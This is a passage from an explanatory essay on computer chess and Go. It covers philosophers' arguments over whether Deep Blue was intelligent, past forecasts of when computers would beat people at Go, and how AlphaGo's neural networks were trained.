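His view of experts fits part of what psychologists had found. Simon and Munakata wrote that a grandmaster almost certainly never looks at more than 1,000 branches before choosing a move, except when following known openings. At its average speed in the match, Deep Blue searched about 23 billion positions in three minutes. Experts do calculate some moves, though, as de Groot's master did.

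Simon also believed that chess masters recognise what matters, and he had built his account of human thought on recognition and selective search. But he thought a program with enough stored patterns could recognise what matters too, and Dreyfus's observation about experts does not rule that out. To rule it out, Dreyfus needed his claim about background understanding, which concerns everyday life much more than chess.

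Dennett answered that people talk of intuition when they do not know how someone does something, and that Deep Blue's intuition would impress them too if nobody knew how it worked. Dreyfus agreed on air to judge by performance, and accepted that a machine could produce "performance full of trickery" in a closed domain. By then he was disputing what the win implied about other tasks much more than whether Deep Blue's way of choosing moves counted as thinking.

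### A machine with the intelligence of a toaster

Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, told the same programme that Kasparov also cared about performance. If a curtain hid the opponent, people would call the play intelligent if it opened on a person and number crunching if it opened on a box. Kasparov thought this made little sense.

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), had already given the strongest argument for examining how a machine produces its behavior. He argued against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. He imagined a team listing every possible conversation, up to an hour long, in which one party's contributions all make sense. The list is finite, because an hour's typing can contain only so many words. Each time a judge types a sentence, a simple machine that stores the list finds the conversations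 that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next line.

In another version, the programmers write one sensible reply to each opening remark, one to each remark that could follow, and so on down a branching tree. This resembles a game tree, except that the programmers have already chosen every reply. Either machine could reply sensibly throughout any conversation of up to an hour, but Block judged that it would have "the intelligence of a toaster"; the intelligence in the replies would be the programmers'.

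Nobody could build Block's machine. By his own rough figures, it would have to store about 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that he was attacking a definition, and that a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible.

He added an example from chess in which Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's move on the second board, waits for the reply, and plays that reply on the first board. The grandmasters are really playing each other, though Jones seems to be holding his own against both. Once people know the method, his results are no longer evidence that he is clever.

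Parts of Deep Blue worked a little like this. The knight sacrifice in the last game of 1997 may have come straight from Deep Blue's stored grandmaster games, and if so, Deep Blue was repeating what grandmasters had worked out, much as Jones did. But no programmer had picked the bishop move in game 2 and stored it in advance.

Searle also wrote that Kasparov's real opponent was a team of engineers and programmers. The team did write the search and the evaluation function, but Block denied that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its designers. Any good pun his lookup machine made would be one that a programmer had already thought of. But if designers instead gave a machine ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even though they owe much of it to their parents.

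Block wrote that the lookup machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps to do with general principles of problem solving and learning, and admitted that he could not say much more. Deep Blue had general rules for deciding where to search further, though it learned very little. It is unclear whether Deep Blue's processing was rich enough, because Block did not say how much richness is enough.

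Block also considered Newell and Simon's proposal that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. He thought the proposal was ambiguous. If averting the explosion means postponing it for long enough, a slimmed-down lookup machine might qualify as intelligent. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since their brains may only postpone it, as Deep Blue certainly did.

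Block's argument establishes that a bad enough method can rule out intelligence, however good the results, but it gives no reason to think that searching a game tree is such a method. Block thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds processed information differently from human ones, so he offers little support to anyone who objects only that Deep Blue did not play chess the way Kasparov does.

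### Blind steps

McDermott, who taught artificial intelligence at Yale, told his students after the 1996 match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He admitted this mistake at the start of his article, a shorter form of which appeared in the *New York Times* on 14 May 1997. He agreed with the critics that Deep Blue was not intelligent, but thought their usual argument for this was bad.

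Critics argued that Deep Blue had no intelligence at all because it went through millions of move sequences "blindly", without understanding the position. McDermott pointed out that this assumes intelligent behaviour must come from intelligent steps. Breaking intelligence down into smaller intelligent steps would leave those steps unexplained, so a complete explanation has to end in steps that are not intelligent, such as the firing of single neurons. If anyone ever builds a truly intelligent computer, its computations will look as blind as Deep Blue's.

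He also asked how critics knew that grandmasters do not examine 200 million positions a second. They usually replied that grandmasters are not aware of doing so, but people are unaware of most of what their brains do. If a grandmaster's skill came mainly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier, the right one would just come to mind, and onlookers would call it insight. They would call a computer mechanical for doing the same thing, because they could see it checking its list.

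His other example was speech recognition. Most systems at the time used a statistical technique called hidden Markov models. A listener's brain might do something similar even if he has never heard of such models and would say that he simply finds the word familiar.

This refutes the argument from blindness, but it does not show that Deep Blue's steps together made it intelligent. Block's lookup machine also works by unintelligent steps, and it is no more intelligent than a toaster. The example of the 10,000 positions involves a person and a machine using the same procedure, but McDermott himself tended to think that grandmasters do not search as Deep Blue did.

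He himself called Deep Blue unintelligent because it was so narrow. It could win a game of chess but could not recognise or pick up a chess piece, or talk about the game afterwards. Near the end of the article he settled on calling it a "little bit" intelligent, with tremendous knowledge of an incredibly narrow area. The two verdicts are compatible if intelligence comes in degrees. But narrowness has nothing to do with brute force, since a program that imitated Kasparov's chess thinking perfectly and did nothing else would be just as narrow.

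### Is Kasparov's brain a search engine?

Dennett went further than McDermott. In MIT Technology Review (2007), he denied that Kasparov chose moves in an entirely different way from Deep Blue. He wrote that Kasparov's brain is, "so far as we know", a massively parallel search engine with outstanding ways of pruning unlikely branches. Both players had to take calculated risks about what to ignore, and both relied on work that others had already done, which Deep Blue got from its designers and Kasparov from coaches, books and earlier players.

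Dennett admitted that Kasparov's search tree must have had a very different shape from Deep Blue's, because Kasparov could dismiss whole regions that the machine had to examine one position at a time. He also noted that Kasparov could extract principles from past games for himself. These are large concessions, because critics who call Deep Blue brute force usually have those differences in mind.

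McDermott then argued that nobody, including Kasparov, knows how Kasparov's brain chooses a move, so there is no evidence that its methods are very different from Deep Blue's. This is an argument from ignorance. If nobody knows how the brain chooses a move, nobody knows that it searches as Deep Blue did either. There was also some evidence of a difference, since masters report considering only a small number of positions, although these reports cover only conscious thought and so are subject to McDermott's warning about introspection.

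Dennett finally argued that neurons know nothing about chess, so any work they do must be brute force "of one sort or another". This is the loose sense of the phrase, broadened to cover every physical process. Used that broadly, it cannot support either a critic's claim that Deep Blue differed from Kasparov or Dennett's claim that they were alike.

Simon told Weber that any computer thinks to some degree when it solves problems selectively, with some sense of where to look for the answer. Deep Blue did this, so Simon said it was thinking, though he allowed that there are different types of thinking. His criterion did not depend on a theory of how Kasparov's neurons worked.

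Weber explained the selectivity as an ability to recognise and discard useless moves, which is only roughly right. Alpha-beta does not work by recognising such moves at a glance, so the search extensions are a better example of what Simon had in mind.

By Simon's definition Deep Blue clearly did think. The difficulty is that many other things do too. Simon's own program, NSS, was more selective than Deep Blue, so it would also count, perhaps as the purer case. Simon would probably not have minded. He did not claim that the machine thought like a grandmaster, and he and Munakata wrote after the rematch that it was still far behind people at recognising patterns and using them for intuition and creativity. Searle could have accepted nearly everything Simon said about how Deep Blue worked. They disagreed about whether selective problem solving counts as thinking when nobody is conscious of doing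 it, and more facts about the chips would not have settled that disagreement.

### Game 2 as a Turing test

One commentator, in *Be Afraid* (Washington Examiner, 1997), accepted that Deep Blue only calculated but still drew the most dramatic conclusion. The essay first ran in the *Weekly Standard*, a conservative magazine, two weeks after the match. It now appears without a byline, but Last (2011), in *Watson. HAL. A.I*, attributes it to the columnist Charles Krauthammer and quotes a matching passage.

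Krauthammer wrote that computers do not reason or think and "simply calculate". In the first game of the 1996 match, Deep Blue's king was under attack, but it used two moves to take a stray pawn because it had calculated that it could get back in time. The position in Game 2 of the rematch was closed and offered few exchanges to calculate. Deep Blue won that game by gradually squeezing Kasparov, and grandmasters said they would have taken its play for a human's. Krauthammer argued that it had therefore passed the Turing test, though only for chess, which he called "a very big caveat".

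In Alan Turing's test, a judge questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Game 2 was not a test of that kind, because the grandmasters knew which side was the computer and were describing an impression. Kasparov's suspicion that a person had stepped in is better evidence, since he seems to have really doubted that a machine chose the moves. But it was one game, and his doubt depended on what he believed computers could not do.

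The essay is even weaker in explaining where the subtlety came from. Krauthammer quoted Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, as saying that the team had put no effort into emulating human thought and that the machine played through sheer speed. Krauthammer inferred that calculation had turned into intuition by itself, and called this alchemy. But people had written the rule about rooks that was critical in this game. Hoane could truthfully deny imitating human thought even though his colleagues had encoded human knowledge, and much of the "feel" that impressed Krauthammer came from that knowledge.

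He also left out the draw that Kasparov missed at the end. Kasparov did not check Deep Blue's play for a mistake because, as Friedel explained on the NewsHour, he assumed a computer playing so well must have calculated everything. About 20 grandmasters in the auditorium missed the draw too.

Krauthammer was alarmed, but he thought a more general machine intelligence might take decades more, and self-awareness perhaps a few centuries.

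### Moving the goalposts

Dennett opened his side of the NewsHour debate by accusing Dreyfus of moving the goalposts. He said that Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could play chess, and now that one had won, he was explaining that chess did not matter. People in artificial intelligence call this pattern the "AI effect": once a machine can do something, people stop counting it as intelligence.

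It annoyed researchers, who felt they were losing credit for their successes. In Taylor and Bringsjord (1997), in *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, a pair of mailing-list posts from the day after the match, Larry Taylor protested at IBM's statement that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Few problems had belonged to the field for longer than chess, he wrote, and now that it had won, "don't take it away from us!" (He also conceded, further down, that the win was a feat of engineering with little bearing on psychology.)

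The charge fits some critics better than others. Dreyfus denied it and read out his 1965 statement that no computer could yet play even amateur chess, which described only the programs of the time. Dennett produced no passage to the contrary on air, so Dreyfus had the stronger case in that exchange. But Dreyfus also claimed that everybody had known computers would eventually win, and Hofstadter, for one, had published the opposite prediction about pure chess programs.

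Hofstadter openly changed his mind about chess. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had ranked it with music and literature as a creative pursuit, but by 1996 he had decided that chess lacked their emotional depth and that music and writing need a soul. He told Weber that he would find it terrible if a computer produced either at an artistic level, so a computer that did so would at least count against his view.

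Deep Blue's victory did not require Searle to change his position. According to his review, Kurzweil had predicted that people would respond to a computer victory by saying chess was never important. Searle saw no reason to say that, because Deep Blue had not spoiled chess, just as a steel robot that nobody could tackle would not spoil football. (Kurzweil complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Searle had misrepresented how his book used Deep Blue.) Searle's view is consistent because no performance could count against it, but for the same reason people cannot use it to predict what machines will fail to do.

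Critics who do change their minds about a test can reasonably argue that the test was a bad one. Chess could test intelligence only if nothing unintelligent could play it well, and nobody knew whether that was true until programmers tried. Slate (1997), in a survey of reactions to the match, gently mocked commentators for discovering that chess was a bad test, but agreed with them. Chess has two players, 32 pieces, 64 squares, clear rules and a single goal, so it suits computers. In the other mailing-list post, Selmer Bringsjord announced a conference paper called "Chess Isn't Tough Enough".

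Those facts about chess were just as true in 1979. A critic who mentions them only after the computer has won may still be right, but others can reasonably ask the critic to name a better test before the next machine passes it. Dennett was working with a team at MIT on a humanoid robot called Cog, and at the end of the programme he asked Dreyfus to name a few tasks that Cog would never manage.

Dreyfus committed himself in advance to the view that Cog would never understand natural language if it worked by following symbolic rules. That view covered only one kind of program. He saw no reason why a computer that simulated the brain's neurons should not be intelligent.

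Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster at the Institute for the Future in California, took the matter more lightly in 1996. In the longer version of his remarks that McCarty posted, he called chess "just a constrained formal problem" and said computers were no smarter than they had been the day before. He wondered what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested a computer that plays Go, or one that can fill in a tax return without being audited.

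Go, like chess, is a constrained formal problem with a fixed board, complete information and exact rules, so anyone who dismissed chess for those reasons should have expected to dismiss Go as well. The obvious difference between the two games in 1996 was that computers still played Go badly.

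## What did experts predict about Go before 2016?

In 1997, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and keen Go player at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". He judged that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing Go program after a few months of study. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Hut told the same reporter, in an article reprinted by the *Deccan Herald*, that he had been "way off, clearly".

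Tech Insider (2016) reported that artificial intelligence experts in the 1990s had expected to wait at least another century, but the only evidence it quoted was Hut's remark.

People who worked on computer games also gave dates, some of them decades apart. The table compares each forecast with March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Stated reason | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
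| Piet Hut, astrophysicist | 1997 | Perhaps a hundred years, maybe longer | A beginner could soon beat every existing program | At least 81 too late |
| David Levy, chess master and writer on computer games | From about 1994 | About 2035 | Too many possible moves; experts cannot explain their judgements | 19 too late |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, designer of Deep Blue's chips | 2007 | Within ten years | Deep Blue's method, with better pruning and far faster chips | 0 (1 too late if he meant 2017) |
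| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | Four years | Past progress, extended forwards | 1 too early |
| Rémi Coulom, author of the Go program Crazy Stone | May 2014 | "Maybe ten years" | None with the figure; he disliked making predictions | 8 too late |
| Michael Bowling, games researcher | 2015 | Five years at most | None recorded | 0 |

The errors are rough. Hut and Coulom both said "maybe", while Hsu and Bowling gave upper limits, which are easier to get right than single dates. The year AI surpassed the best human players is also debatable. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Using 2017 would change the error of each single-date forecast by a year but leave the forecasters' ranking largely unchanged.

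### Hsu's plan for a faster Deep Blue

Hsu expected brute force to succeed in Go as it had in chess. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he wrote that a machine of world-champion strength was possible within ten years by "brute force, basically". He thought the leading Go programmers of the day, who belittled brute force, were repeating the mistake of the chess programmers who had insisted on selective search.

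Hsu wanted to deal with the width of the tree by combining alpha-beta with null-move pruning, which Deep Blue had not used. In null-move pruning, the program lets one side pass, so that the opponent moves twice, and then searches less deeply than usual. If the side that passed still has a good position, the program drops the branch. In chess this occasionally fails, because passing is illegal and some positions are lost only because the player has to move. Go allows passing, so it avoids this problem.

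When a program also uses null moves inside these reduced searches, the effective branching factor seems to fall from the square root of the number of moves, which is alpha-beta's best case, to the fourth root. For Go's 250 moves, the fourth root is about 4, compared with a branching factor of about 6 for chess with alpha-beta alone. Hsu concluded that a machine no faster than Deep Blue could search 12 ply in Go.

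But it could not score the positions it reached. A stone counts towards territory only if the opponent cannot capture it, and Hsu estimated that determining whether one group of stones could be captured might require searching 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions. A board may easily have more than ten groups that affect each other. In the worst case, working through their combinations would require searching something like a million to the tenth power positions.

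Hsu proposed storing the result of each local fight with a map of the points it depended on. Until a move touched one of those points, the program could reuse the result anywhere in the search tree. He thought it "conceivable" that this would bring the work of scoring a position back down to searching a million positions at most.

The machine would then need to be about a million times as fast as Deep Blue, a speed Hsu projected by multiplying three factors of 100. A single modern chip could be 100 times as fast as all of Deep Blue, 480 such chips working together would add at least another factor of 100, and ten years of improvement in chip manufacturing would add the last. His gut feeling was that a trillion positions a second, about a hundredth of the projected speed, would be enough.

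AlphaGo won within Hsu's ten years, but it used Monte Carlo tree search, a method he had rejected. Alan Levinovitz's 2014 *WIRED* article, *The Mystery of Go*, quotes him as saying that Monte Carlo techniques "won't play a significant role" in a machine that could beat the best players. Hsu's own machine might also have worked, but his plan assumed that stored results would stay usable when fights interacted and that top Go players calculate about as deeply as top chess players. Nobody had tested either assumption at that scale.

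Others had also expected computers to win at Go as they had at chess, but did not say when. In 2002, *Forget chess*, from the chess software company ChessBase, quoted David Fotland, who wrote the commercial program The Many Faces of Go. He thought that writing a strong Go program would teach people more about making computers think like humans than chess had. ChessBase's staff disagreed, and thought "a number-crunching brute force solution" was far more likely to come first.

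### Why Levy said 2035

Most of the pessimists thought Go required human intuition. The *New York Times* reporter who interviewed Hut wrote in 1997 that a computer would need to recognise subtle patterns and draw on intuitive knowledge to play even a decent game of Go. He added that beating a human champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming "as good as the real thing". In 2016, he wrote that this no longer seemed so true.

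Levy set out the argument from intuition most fully. In 1968 he bet £500, more than half his annual salary, that no computer would beat him in a chess match within ten years, and he won. He later correctly predicted that 1997 would be the first year in which a program beat a reigning world chess champion. He was also right that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. After that, as he recalled in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he told anyone who would listen that there would be no Go program of world-champion strength until about 2035.

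Levy gave two reasons. Go has 361 possible opening moves and chess has 20, so Go's game tree is far larger. Strong Go players also often cannot explain why one position is better than another. They may say that a side has "better shape", but cannot define shape or put a number on it. He asked how programmers could make rapid progress if they could not get this knowledge from the experts.

This argument assumes that a program's knowledge has to come from explanations. That was already doubtful several years before AlphaGo, because rollouts need nothing from experts beyond the rules. In August 2009, a program called Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, in an even game on a 9 × 9 board. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, who had worked on Fuego, called it "a know-nothing machine" that based its decisions on random choices and statistics (*Go-bot, Go*, 2014). Levy could have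 objected that Go is much easier on a 9 × 9 board. Still, Fuego showed that programmers could make progress without extracting any knowledge from masters.

AlphaGo's networks avoided the problem in another way, by learning from moves that people had played. Levy admitted his error before the Lee match and attributed it to not having expected Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, to take up Go. That explains why a strong team appeared when it did, but it does not address the assumption that made 2035 seem reasonable.

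Many Go players were even more doubtful. Will Lockhart, who directed a documentary about the game, told Levinovitz that people who knew how strong professionals were could not be sure that computers would ever catch up. Levinovitz also described a study in which Michael Harré, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sydney, tried to predict players' moves from the local arrangement of stones. The moves became steadily more predictable as players got stronger, but less predictable as players approached professional level. Harré's best guess was that the rest of the board had started to influence their decisions. The finding suggests that a program relying on local patterns would fall short of professional strength, but it doesn't show how long a better program would take to develop.

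### The show of hands in 2012

In June 2012, the Association for Computing Machinery celebrated the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. About 33 winners of its Turing Award, computing's highest honour, were due to attend. During one panel, the moderator asked when computers would win at Go.

He put the question first to Ken Thompson, a co-inventor of the Unix operating system and one of the builders of the chess machine Belle. Thompson described a computer chess championship around 1980 at which the participants had said when they thought a computer would beat the world champion. All of them except him, he said, had been far too optimistic. He was very pessimistic about Go as well. (His own date for chess had been 2011, which was 14 years after the event.)

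The moderator then asked for a show of hands, starting at 90 years and coming down ten years at a time. A fair number of people chose ten years. When he asked who expected less than ten, one man raised his hand, and the audience laughed. AlphaGo beat Lee less than four years later.

Some of the 33 prizewinners may have got it right. The audience included many other people, and nobody recorded whose hands went up. Many people never raised a hand, perhaps because they expected a wait of more than 90 years or preferred not to guess in public. The question was also ambiguous. "Ten years" could mean about ten years or within ten years, and anyone who meant the second was right. Thompson had also just warned the audience against optimism, and counting down from 90 put the long waits first.

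The man who said less than ten years gave little reason for his prediction. He mentioned the analysis of facial expressions and called the problem human as well as logical, and the moderator told him he had spoken like a true poker player. The episode is decent evidence that a roomful of computer scientists found an early win at Go funny, but poor evidence of what the best-informed people in the room believed.

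### How strong were the programs?

By 2012, two kinds of results showed how strong Go programs were. Programs played people on KGS, an online Go server that gives its players amateur ranks, and they played professionals at a handicap, where the weaker side places several stones before the game starts. Each handicap stone makes up for a difference of roughly one amateur rank.

| Date | Program | Result |
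|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Fuego | Beat a top professional on a 9 × 9 board, no handicap |
| March 2012 | Zen | Beat a leading professional with a four-stone handicap |
| June 2012 | Zen | Ranked 5 dan on KGS |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Beat Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan professional, with four stones |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Beat Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan professional, with four stones |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Lost an even match to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan, after winning the first game |
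| Late 2015 | darkfmcts3 (Facebook) | Ranked 5 dan on KGS |
| January 2016 | Zen19X | Briefly ranked around 7 dan on KGS |

Go programs had gone from losing against near-beginners to beating most amateurs in about fifteen years. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected the available ratings and found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Faster hardware could explain around half of the gain, though each doubling of computing power helped less than the one before.

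A program ranked 5 dan in 2012 was less than five stones weaker than the best players, because professional ranks are much closer together than amateur ones. At that rate of one stone a year, programs would catch up around 2017.

Both figures are roughly consistent with other evidence. Zen won with a four-stone handicap in 2012, which fits a gap of under five stones. If programs gained a stone a year for 30 years, the best in 1982 should have been 30 stones weaker than 5 dan, or about 26 kyu. Beginners start at about 30 kyu, and Grace's later timeline has programs playing better than beginners by 1987. This is only loose support, because Fotland warned that the early figures are poor. Programs rarely played in human tournaments then, so their ratings are mostly informed guesses.

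In 2014, the same record could have supported a gloomier conclusion. Crazy Stone still needed four handicap stones against Yoda, the same number Zen had needed in 2012. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that programs had improved dramatically after Monte Carlo methods arrived around 2005, but more slowly in the past few years. They rated the best programs as strong amateurs on the full board and expected them to match human grandmasters "eventually".

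Coulom made his "maybe ten years" forecast after that game with Yoda. Closing a four-stone gap in ten years means gaining 0.4 stones a year, which is much slower than the long-run average but faster than the handicap games since 2012 seemed to show, so his forecast was a reasonable reading of the recent evidence. Levy's forecast of 2035 required progress to slow to about 0.2 stones a year for two decades.

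However, three handicap games against three different professionals are weak evidence of a slowdown. The winning margin is also an unreliable guide, because a program that counts won and lost rollouts doesn't take the size of its lead into account. According to the game record in the University of Alberta's *Densei-sen, Chofu, Japan 2014*, Crazy Stone was ten points ahead on the board with only three small moves left. It then gave back seven points by playing inside its own territory and won by 2.5.

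The 2017 estimate benefits from hindsight, because it is easy to choose a trend once the answer is known. Yamashita's forecast does not have this problem. He extended the trend in 2011 and got a crossover in four years, according to *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), an essay that appeared the day before the Lee match. Brundage conceded that Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the exercise around 2014, because progress had slowed, but doubted that any such calculation would have put the crossover ten years away.

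A trend in the strength of existing programs also doesn't account for someone spending much more on the problem. Individuals and small groups developed the programs behind these figures, while DeepMind assigned 15 to 20 people and far more hardware to AlphaGo. Brundage thought this might have put AlphaGo a few years ahead of the reported trend, and that forecasters should have allowed for the possibility.

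### Neural networks before AlphaGo

One sign of a better method was a comment on a May 2014 blog post that reproduced part of *The Mystery of Go*. A reader named Alex Lamb asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own play. He said this would not reach the state of the art, but that it would be interesting to see where it failed.

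Within months, researchers were publishing results from networks trained to imitate expert moves. A group in Edinburgh found that these networks played better with more computing power, according to *Human vs Machine*, a CNRS News article by the researchers Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud. In December 2014, Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver reported a network that beat GNU Go, an older conventional program, in 97 percent of games. GNU Go was much weaker than Zen or Crazy Stone, but the network chose its moves without any search. Huang and Silver were later the first two names on the AlphaGo paper.

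In late 2015, one or two researchers at Facebook combined a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search in the Go program darkfmcts3. Brundage notes that it gained two or three dan in a few months, which would have taken two or three years at the earlier rate of progress. Zen19X's brief rise to around 7 dan was also reportedly due to neural networks.

Hut, Hsu, Yamashita and Coulom all made their forecasts before these results existed, so it would be unfair to fault them for ignoring the results. That criticism applies more fairly to anyone who was still saying "ten years" at the end of 2015.

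### Was "a decade away" the consensus?

When DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui in January 2016, many people said it had come about a decade earlier than experts expected. In the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016), Victoria Krakovna said that many experts had not expected computers to crack Go in the next decade. Cauwet and Teytaud wrote that the field had expected to wait about another ten years. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* still describes the program as beating a world champion "a decade before experts thought possible".

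Some of the surprise was real. In Business Insider's *A Google AI program just beat a human champion*, Martin Müller, one of Fuego's developers, said that if asked a week earlier whether this would happen, he would have said "no way". Toby Manning of the British Go Association, who refereed the match, had expected Fan Hui to win. But few people had committed in print to a ten-year wait. The clearest case is Coulom, who gave a hedged estimate of ten years in 2014, which left eight years to go in January 2016.

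Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go, and he argued that the claim that experts had expected it to take another decade rested on "cherry-picked and unscientific" polls. He and others had said on Twitter, well before the announcement, that Coulom was too pessimistic. Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was five years away at most. Brundage also cited the game developer Alex Champandard, who recalled that game AI experts at a gathering about a year earlier had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go.

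Like the evidence for the decade, this evidence consists of a few remarks that somebody remembered after the result was known, and people are more likely to remember the ones that came true. It does show that informed people disagreed, but nobody knows what the typical expert thought because nobody surveyed a representative sample.

### Between the two matches

In the six weeks between the announcement and the Lee match, many people who had seen AlphaGo's games and the paper describing it still favoured Lee to win.

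In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Jonathan Schaeffer compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy who lacked experience and said he would bet on the human. He pointed to chess, where the Deep Blue team's machines had started beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 but took eight more years to beat the world champion. He still thought AlphaGo might beat the best players within a year or two. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50 percent chance.

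Cauwet and Teytaud explained why beating Fan Hui proved little about whether AlphaGo could beat Lee. Fan ranked only around 600th or 700th in the world. Experts who had studied the games thought that he had led for much of the match and that Lee would have won comfortably from the same positions. DeepMind's engineers agreed that the October version would have lost to Lee, but said that the current one, five months later, was much stronger. Everyone else was still judging the October version. Cauwet and Teytaud pointed out that only DeepMind could test the current one, so its optimism might prove reliable.

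Brundage tried to get around this by estimating AlphaGo's rating. DeepMind's paper gave Elo ratings for versions of AlphaGo running on different amounts of hardware, with two seconds per move. He extrapolated to the equivalent of about five minutes per move, roughly what the match would allow, and got a rating of around 3500, close to Lee's. He assumed that extra computing power would keep helping as much at higher levels as it had at lower ones, which he admitted might be false. His estimate also left out any improvement in the program since October. Because DeepMind was working on every part of the program and Hassabis seemed confident, Brundage gave AlphaGo "a very good chance".

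Lee, who lost the match 4–1, had at first expected to win 5–0, or 4–1 at worst. The day before it began, he told reporters in Seoul that he might not win by such a large margin (Le Roux and Mollard, 2016, *Game over?*).

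## How did AlphaGo choose its moves?

AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out the moves worth searching and to score unfinished positions, two things earlier Go programs did badly. Silver and colleagues describe the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015. The version that beat Lee Sedol five months later worked in much the same way, with better networks and faster hardware.

### Learning to predict human moves

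A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers train it by running it on examples and repeatedly changing the weights a little so that its output moves closer to the right answer.

AlphaGo's policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games played on KGS by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. At each position, the training raised the probability of the move the player had chosen. This took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors.

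The network processes the board as an image. Its first layer passes small filters, five points wide, across the board, and the next eleven layers pass filters three points wide across the results. Early layers respond to local arrangements of stones, and later layers respond to combinations of these. The probability of a move can depend on stones up to 13 lines away, so the network is not limited to the local patterns that Michael Harré had found to be of little help in predicting professionals' moves.

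DeepMind had kept a million positions out of the training data to test the network. The network's first choice matched the human's move in 57.0 percent of them, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier result. Its choices in the other 43 percent may also have been good, since a position often has several good moves.

In its matches, AlphaGo used a smaller, faster network than the 57 percent version. It took about 5 milliseconds per position and predicted 55.4 percent of the human moves. The 57 percent version looked at each position in all eight rotations and reflections and averaged the results, which took 55 milliseconds. Without search, this larger network won 69 percent of games against the smaller one. But when DeepMind put it into AlphaGo's search, it won only 5 percent, because the search got through far fewer positions in the same time.

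People had also written some Go knowledge into the program. Besides the positions of the stones, the network received facts calculated from the rules, such as how many stones a move would capture. It was also told whether ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the board, would work. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used only the stones, according to Google DeepMind (2017). Unlike Deep Blue, AlphaGo had no opening book.

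DeepMind trained a second, much cruder predictor, called the rollout policy, to choose moves in rollouts. It used small patterns around the last move and each candidate move, and it predicted only 24.2 percent of expert moves. But it picked a move in 2 microseconds, while the policy network took about 3 milliseconds. A rollout could last hundreds of moves, so the policy network would have been far too slow.

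### Learning from its own games

A network that imitates people learns to play the moves they would play, whether or not those moves help it win. DeepMind therefore copied the policy network and trained the copy to win games against earlier versions of itself.

After each game, the training changed the weights to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely. This also made bad moves in won games more likely and good moves in lost games less likely. But good moves appear more often on the winning side, so these errors tend to average out over many games. The network played against earlier versions of itself, chosen at random from a pool, because a network that plays only its latest version may learn tactics that fail against other opponents. The training took one day and 1.28 million games.

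The new network won more than 80 percent of its games against the one that only imitated people. DeepMind also matched it against Pachi, the open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations a move. The network did no search. It assigned probabilities to the moves available in the current position and picked one at random according to those probabilities. It won 85 percent of the games, compared with 11 percent for the best earlier network trained only on human moves.

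Silver and colleagues say in their summary that the networks without search matched the best Monte Carlo programs. That is true of Pachi but probably not of the strongest commercial programs. In DeepMind's tournament, the imitating network played without search at an Elo rating of 1517, against 1929 for Crazy Stone and 1888 for Zen. The self-trained network's 80 percent score against the imitating network is worth about 240 Elo points, which would put it at around 1760. Even so, a program that did not look ahead was playing at the level of a strong amateur.

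### Scoring unfinished positions

The value network takes a position and estimates the outcome of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. It does the same job as Deep Blue's evaluation function, but it learned to judge positions from examples labelled with the final result of the game, not from criteria that people wrote down.

DeepMind first tried training the value network on every position in the KGS games, but this failed. A game supplies nearly 200 positions on average, each differing from the one before by a single stone, and all of them are labelled with the same result. The 30 million positions therefore gave the network only 160,000 separate results to learn from, and it could reduce its error by memorising which game a position came from and who had won. As a result, its mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and result) was 0.19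 on the games it had seen but 0.37 on new games.

To keep the network from memorising games, DeepMind generated 30 million new ones and took one position from each. For variety, the imitating network played each game up to a randomly chosen point, and the program then made one random legal move. The self-trained network played both sides from there to the end. DeepMind kept only the position just after the random move, together with the final result. The network trained on these positions had an error of 0.226 on them and 0.234 on new ones.

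Silver and colleagues tested the value network on positions from expert games, comparing its predictions with the average outcome of 100 rollouts from each position. The value network was more accurate than rollouts by the fast rollout policy at every stage of the game. Rollouts by the self-trained policy network were slightly more accurate than the value network, but they took 15,000 times as much computation.

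### The search rule

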